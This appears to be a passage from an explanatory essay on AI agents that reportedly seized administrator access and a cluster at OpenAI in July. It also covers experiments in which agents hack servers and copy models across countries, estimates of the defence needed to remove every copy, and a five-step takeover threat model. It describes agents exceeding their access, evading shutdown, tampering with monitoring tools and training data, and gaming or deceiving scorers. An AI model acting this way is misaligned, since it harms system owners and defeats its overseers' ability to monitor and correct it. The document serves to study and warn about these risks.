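Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has written. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server. Without needing any of the earlier agents to be running, they used this material to regain administrator access and then took control of a connected cluster.

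The clean-up was a big job. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and all models derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies it had kept elsewhere.

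OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but the fix didn't last, partly because a new server couldn't remove a habit the model had already learned. The agents that set up the message board on 8 July came from the research model, which had been trained while the first board was in use. Anyone trying to end such an episode has to stop the running agents, find what they left behind, and then decide whether the model is safe to run again. OpenAI owned the machines and the model, but a company that only rents an agent can do the first two and has to trust the developer with the third.

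### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that could copy itself wouldn't have to find others to recruit. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) described agents that acquire money and computers, run more copies of themselves and evade shutdown. METR thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. It nevertheless gave tests for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

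Early tests measured the necessary skills one at a time. RepliBench, which AISI researchers published in 2025, covered obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running, but it did not test the whole sequence. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

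In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. They scored agents by the share of runs that ended with a working copy, excluding runs in which the agent refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
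|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model called Qwen instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stay with their developers. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, managed it in 33% of runs on a single graphics processor of a kind that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which declined in 46 of its 82 runs.

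Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave one instruction to an agent on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there, which did the same to a server in Finland, and that copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

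The conditions were very favourable to the agents. Each server had a single easy flaw, no security software, and login details stored where a real company would rarely keep them. The researchers had also told the agents where to find the target and made sure it had the right hardware. Few machines on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think finding ones an agent can break into is probably the main obstacle in practice. In separate tests, a larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets also differed. However, the leading models in the study date from February and March 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, which would probably do better in all these respects.

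An agent that can copy itself may not try to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have got models to try by putting them under pressure, for instance by telling them they would be replaced. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents spreading on their own. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more alarmed. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

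The experts are probably right about the next year or so, since criminals have the motive that agents have mostly lacked. Whether a criminal launched the agent matters less to the victims than it might seem. A criminal who launches a self-copying agent may lose control of it, as the people behind NotPetya appear to have done, and from then on the agent is no easier to stop than one that escaped by itself.

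### Shutting down every copy

To contain a spreading agent, defenders have to remove copies faster than it makes them. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds a third of the time, it produces a new copy every three hours on average. The number of copies then keeps growing unless defenders remove the average copy within three hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In ten days, one copy would produce 80 others at that rate, and those would also be producing copies.

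Removing every copy is harder than slowing the spread. If 1,000 copies exist and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, about ten will survive, and any of them could start spreading again. To have a 90% chance of finding every copy, defenders would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one. They would also have to repair the flaws that let the copies in, or the survivors could return to the same machines.

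The Conficker worm, which spread to millions of Windows computers from late 2008, is a discouraging precedent. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, and an international group of companies and researchers cut the worm off from the websites where it looked for instructions, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later. The infection did little further harm because nobody could send it orders. A copied AI model carries its instructions with it and can work out its next step, so cutting it off from its creator would achieve much less.

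Conficker could run on almost any office computer, but an AI model needs costly hardware whose owner has good reason to check how it is being used. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Anyone looking could see a transfer of that size or a suddenly busy processor. Air and colleagues warn that these signs are easy to mistake for normal work, because companies working with AI move large models around every day. But the main cloud companies could search their own machines, which would leave the agent with far fewer and worse places to hide. This defence will weaken as capable models shrink enough to run on home computers.

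In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky doubts that switching off servers would stop a sufficiently large population of AIs. He suggests that the AIs could persuade or pay people to rent property and servers for them, so that on paper everything belonged to a human. He also argues that a balance of power among many AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs coordinated with one another, which he assumes they would. After July, there is some evidence of such coordination among copies of a single model, but very little among AIs from different developers.

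### The route through the AI company

Cotra thinks the most dangerous place for agents to multiply is inside the company that built them. An agent that escapes onto the internet has to find processors, pay for them and hide from their owners, whereas an AI developer already has the processors and the weights. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

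Her argument concerns what she calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on the company's machines that no human started and nobody monitors. It goes roughly like this:

1. Agents gain enough access to launch others, perhaps a hundred or perhaps ten thousand, using a share of computing power small enough to escape notice.
2. They interfere with the tools that staff use to monitor the company's systems.
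3. Each time the company finishes a new model, they bring it into the group, or tamper with its training data beforehand so that it will cooperate.
4. The company hands over more and more of its research to AI, and the group comes to control how future models turn out.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models.

Cotra wrote in late August that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Platformer quotes her as saying that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries about agents that start with a petty aim, such as passing an impossible test, and create helpers to pursue it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a similar account of the motive, saying that training rewards models for convincing people, by whatever means they can find, that they have solved a problem.

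If she is right, most of society's defences would have nothing to react to until very late, because the agents wouldn't need to move money, break into anyone else's servers or buy hardware. Laws that require a developer to report an incident don't help until the developer knows about it. Banks, power companies and security teams would still be in place at the fifth step, but they would face a very large number of agents, possibly including the ones they had bought to protect themselves.

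The July agents are also the best evidence against Cotra. She acknowledges that they hardly thought about people at all. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that they set off an alarm, and staff began stopping the tests within hours. Cotra replies that they were careless about humans only because they believed an automated scorer, not a person, was checking on them. She thinks that if they had read that people review the transcripts, they might have put the same ingenuity into deceiving people. That seems plausible, given how much trouble they took over a check that didn't exist, but nobody has run the experiment. The research model is locked away, and METR couldn't test it.

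A developer also has more control over its own machines than anyone has over the internet. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could block a test everywhere, rebuild a cluster and withdraw a model. It has since tested an automatic reviewer, which it already offers to customers, on records of the July attack, and in preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is a strong objection to the idea that a rogue deployment would be unstoppable, but a weaker one to the idea that it could go unnoticed, because the investigators also depend on AI. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and, as Platformer notes, couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

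Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, considered whether such a group might already exist at OpenAI. He thought the public evidence was consistent with it, since the agents had the access they would have needed, but he doubted it because "we'd see the fires from space by now". Agents that acted conspicuously would have been noticed, but his reasoning is weaker for patient ones. METR's investigation also didn't cover events after 13 July.

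The argument's length also weakens it. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. At 80% a step, it has about a 33% chance. Nobody can estimate the individual steps well enough to choose between those figures, and Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" described how the incident felt to her, not a measurement. The later steps also take time, during which staff might notice contradictions or an outsider might ask where the computing power was going. Cotra accepts that a slower pace would give people more chances to catch a hidden group, but she doesn't think it would guarantee that they did.
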